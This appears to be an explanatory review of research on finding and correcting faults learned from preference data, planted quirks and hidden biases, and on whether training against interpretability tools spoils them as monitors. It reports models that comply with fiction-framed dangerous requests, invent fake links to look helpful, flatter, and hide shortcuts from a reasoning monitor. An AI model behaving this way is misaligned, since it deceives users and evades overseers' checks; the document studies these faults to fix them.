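Suppose an answer with links earns a reward of 2, the same answer without links earns 1.5, and *s* is 1 with links and 0 without. With *λ* = 0.5 both answers earn 1.5, so training no longer favors links. A larger *λ* would make the model avoid them.

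Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted behavior to the prompt during training, such as an instruction to include links. Because the model learns to include links in response to the instruction, it is less likely to include them when the instruction is removed. Activation steering shifts the activations at an inner layer toward the unwanted concept during training, so that the weights do not have to change to produce it. The steering is turned off after training.

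All four methods treat concepts as independent, and Bhalla and colleagues tested what happens when they are not. They tried to stop Llama from learning one formatting habit at a time: bold type, dashes, emoji, horizontal lines or tables. They could count each habit exactly with a text search, so the results did not depend on anyone's judgment. Reward shaping and removing individual words worked best overall. But targeting one habit usually reduced the others as well, because many of the detectors detected formatting in general. Detectors made from the autoencoder's features were more selective but reduced the targeted habit less.

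### Refusals, links and physics

The most serious finding concerned safety. Dolci contains pairs in which the chosen answer complies with a dangerous request and the rejected answer is a refusal. Many present the request as fiction. One prompt casts the model as a rogue AI that has to find a drug dealer in a world without ethics, and the chosen answer complies. After DPO, a model that had refused to help with an illegal gun modification for a "thriller novel" tried to help.

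Standard tests with harmful requests confirmed the prediction in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. After DPO, the models refused fewer of these requests. They also refused fewer harmless ones, which was an improvement. A good correction had to restore refusals of harmful requests without also restoring refusals of harmless ones. Reward shaping was the only method that did this fairly consistently across the models, and it kept much of the gain in general ability. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent benefit.

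The table lists the main cases and how far the best correction went. In the first five, nobody had planted the behavior.

| Behavior after DPO | Result of the best correction |
|---|---|
| Fewer refusals of dangerous requests | Largely fixed, mainly by reward shaping |
| Invented links on sensitive topics | Significantly fewer, but still more than before DPO |
| Praise for nonsense physics | Lower on average, not statistically significant |
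| Crude fan fiction | Lower on average, not statistically significant |
| Recognizing which test a question comes from | Lower on average, not statistically significant |
| Planted goblins | Greatly reduced |

The invented links appeared when people asked for resources on sensitive subjects, such as recovery from a problem at work. After training, the model offered many more links, and the researchers checked them by hand and found that almost none were real. Goodfire describes the model as having learned what helpfulness looks like to a rater. This resembles the false grasp, because a person who compares two answers without opening the links cannot tell whether they are real.

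The physics case shows how a general test can miss a specific fault. The researchers expected DPO to make the model flatter users more, but scores on standard flattery tests hardly changed. Flattery increased only on prompts containing profound-sounding nonsense about physics, where the model had previously answered neutrally and now praised the user. This was difficult to correct because the data contained few other examples of flattery to separate it from. On the general tests, stronger reward shaping reduced flattery only to its level before DPO, which was already high, and very strong shaping began to damage the model's other abilities.

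In the fan fiction, characters relax by a pond and pass gas, and the fish die of the smell. The chosen answers describe this vividly, while the rejected ones are polite refusals. Hardly anyone would think to test for this fault, so a user could find it only by browsing. Bhalla and colleagues removed the pairs that matched a text search, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write such stories. They then found a much larger group of similar stories in the examples the Olmo developers had used at the earlier imitation stage. They suspect that the model already had the tendency and that related pairs strengthened it. Deleting the examples that seem responsible for a behavior therefore may not eliminate it.

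In the fifth case, the model was better after DPO at naming the well-known dataset a question came from. A model that has learned details of a test may score well on it without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

These corrections are slower than the ones in Crayons. A user can browse the groups of pairs immediately, but she has to retrain and test the model to see whether a correction worked.

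### The planted goblins

Bhalla and colleagues deliberately trained a fault into a model so that they could test the corrections on one they understood. At the imitation stage, they rewrote the example answers for 5% of the prompts to mention goblins. For 5% of the DPO prompts, they added preference pairs in which only the chosen answer mentioned goblins. The model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated test questions. All four kinds of correction substantially reduced these mentions. The researchers repeated the experiment with cheerfulness, avoidance of conflict, formality and overconfidence. Removing individual words worked less well for these traits because they don't depend on particular words.

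Goodfire presents the goblin test as proof that the method can both find and fix a known fault, but the evidence for fixing is stronger. To make the detector, Bhalla and colleagues generated a separate set of answers with and without the trait, which required knowing what the trait was. A trait that appears in half of all answers is also easy to notice after brief use of the model, without any special method.

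*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) examines more generally how much one can learn from planted behaviors. The researchers trained 61 small language models to each have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They planted each quirk in seven ways. In some cases they gave finished models extra training on the quirk, as is usual in such research. In others, they worked the quirk into the real preference data and repeated the original DPO stage. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, because a more frequent quirk would be easier to find.

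They then tried to discover the quirks from the models' internal numbers, using prompts that had nothing to do with cakes, food or submarines. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal numbers in plain language. Its success varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the quirk. Investigators using the oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time, averaged over all the directly trained models. The figure was 10.8% for quirks worked into the real DPO data and 16.3% for models that had picked up a quirk by imitating the answers of another model that had it.

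No simple rule predicted which models' quirks would be hard to find. Mixing the quirk's training data with an equal amount of unrelated text made the quirk harder to find in some models and easier in others. Replacing the submarine examples with newly generated ones made that quirk harder to find, although the models mentioned submarines just as often. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so the variation was not just noise.

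These results do not apply directly to Bhalla and colleagues' method, which examines the data before training rather than the finished model. Szablewski and colleagues also used models with only about a billion weights. The goblin test was more realistic than most in that the goblins were mixed into real preference data. But the goblins appeared in about 50% of answers to unrelated prompts, while the quirks in the 61 models appeared in at most 1%. Success with one conspicuous trait, planted in one way, is weak evidence that the method would succeed with others. The refusals and the invented links are more convincing because the researchers did not plant them.

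### Predicting behavior from an average

Unlike the pairs about fiction and fish, some training data can change a model's behavior without looking odd to someone who reads it. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed earlier work in building datasets that make a model favor pandas, New York, the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They screened the examples so that the data appeared unrelated to the favorite. Such data can consist only of lists of numbers. Neither a keyword search nor a language model that read the data detected any risk.

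Their method, Data2Behavior, runs the training examples through the untrained model and averages the internal numbers at the end of each example:

*h* = (1/*n*) Σ *h*ᵢ.

It then asks the model a test question, such as what its favorite animal is, while adding *αh* to the model's internal numbers, and counts how often the answer is "panda". (Data2Behavior is the task, and MDF is the method.) The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favorite.

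| Favorite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The prediction for Reagan was in the right direction, but a developer who expected 22% would have been unprepared for the actual 98%. The prediction for New York was in the wrong direction. Training on ordinary data also made the model stop naming New York, so the drop may have come from the training rather than the hidden bias.

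The prediction took about seven and a half minutes of computing, compared with 28 to 42 minutes for the training it replaced. However, Wang and colleagues tried values of *α* up to 8 and reported the best result, and someone who has not yet trained the model does not know which value will be best. The average also contained a strong signal because every example in these datasets carried the bias. If only 0.1% of the examples carried it, as with the small groups in Dolci, the bias's share of the average would be a thousandth as large. Wang and colleagues leave such mixtures to future work.

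Bhalla and colleagues' method is better suited to finding a fault that nobody suspects, which is the main difficulty here. Data2Behavior can only check for things that someone thinks to ask about, and nobody would ask about ponds and fish. Its advantage is that nobody has to recognize a pattern in the examples, so it might give a warning about lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader.

### Who tested the method

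Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results because it is building predictive data debugging into Silico, a product for companies that train models. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Goodfire discussed a possible acquisition or partnership. Ai2, the institute that released Dolci, published an account in September 2026 that describes Goodfire's experiments without replicating them.

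The data is open, which partly makes up for this. Goodfire has put its map of Dolci online, so anyone can look up the pairs about fiction and judge whether they reward compliance. Outsiders cannot do the same for most commercial models, whose preference data is private.

### Choosing what to learn from each example

Goodfire wants to control what a model learns during training. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), Goodfire co-founder Thomas McGrath gives the example of a text that does simple mathematics in the style of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at mathematics and also starts to talk like a pirate. At present, a developer has to accept both changes or neither.

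McGrath's proposal begins with the gradient, the direction in which a training example would push the model's internal numbers. For each feature of a sparse autoencoder, the method calculates how far this push points along the feature, multiplies that by how strongly the feature responds to the text, and averages over the words. This gives a list of what the model would learn from the example, with entries such as mathematics, pirate speech and sentences that begin with "So". A person who says "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate" could then have the pirate entries removed and the mathematics kept. A language model with a set of written principles could make this kind of choice for every example in the training data.

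This would be a very direct form of interactive machine learning, because the person would correct each lesson before the model learned it. According to McGrath, simply deleting the pirate direction from the gradient does not work, because the model finds another way to represent pirate speech. He reports that other algorithms avoid this problem, but his essay gives too little detail for a reader to judge. Penalties on image models failed similarly when the shortcut could move to an unmarked region.

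### Can a training tool remain an independent check?

Many safety researchers hope that developers can train a model by its behavior alone and then use interpretability tools to check whether it behaves well for the right reasons. If the same tools also guide the training, a good result may only show that the model has learned to satisfy them. A forum post, *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026), calls this an instance of "The Most Forbidden Technique" and argues that any interpretability method degrades when training optimizes against it. The post leaves open whether selecting parts of the gradient is different from penalizing bad thoughts. One reply argues that the optimization pressure moves into the parts of the model that nobody understands.

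Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model then discussed its shortcuts less often but took more of them without mentioning them. Bhalla and colleagues saw a milder effect inside a model. After they used a refusal direction to steer the model during training, that direction had less influence on its refusals. Recalculating the direction from the trained model only partly restored its influence. Steering on the rejected answers instead of the chosen ones largely avoided the problem.

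*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) defends this research but names the loss of an independent check as the strongest concern. The post argues that all training optimizes an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and that whether internal measures are worse stand-ins than behavior is an unanswered empirical question. A critic replies in a comment that the objection was to helping leading AI companies use these methods for money, not to the research itself.

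McGrath accepts that the tension is real and gives two answers. The first comes from an experiment on hallucinations, in which a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal numbers) supplied the reward. The probe read a frozen copy of the model rather than the model in training, so the trained model could not increase its reward by changing the internal numbers that the probe read. It could still learn to write false statements that the probe could not detect from the copy. McGrath reports that hallucinations fell, that the method kept working over billions of tokens, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. This is evidence that a detection tool can keep working after it is used for training, though the experiment covered only one behavior.

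McGrath's second answer is to use one set of tools for training and another for testing. Training needs fast tools, such as sparse autoencoders, while a test before release can use slower ones, such as activation oracles. For the same reason, researchers working on image and text models checked a corrected model with an explanation method they had not used to correct it. McGrath concedes that the plan is hypothetical and that tools that share an assumption about how models store information could fail together.

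The plan also requires the reserved tools to work well, and the evidence is discouraging. McGrath would keep activation oracles for the test, but in Szablewski and colleagues' experiments they helped investigators find only about a tenth of the quirks planted in real preference data. Larger models and better oracles may change this. Until they do, behavioral tests on data the developers kept out of training, like the harmful requests in the refusal study, are a more dependable check for any fault someone has thought of.

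Developers may soon have less choice about whether to examine a model's internals. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that his team at Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to catch misaligned behavior as it happens in training and to anticipate how training will shape a model. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so monitoring only what it writes reveals less of what led to an answer.

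When developers try one repair after another until a monitor stops flagging a behavior, the process can become similar to training against the monitor. Suppose each repair has a 20% chance of removing the behavior and a 10% chance of only hiding it from the monitor. A third of the models that eventually pass will still have the behavior. A second monitor that the developers did not consult while choosing the repair could catch some of these.
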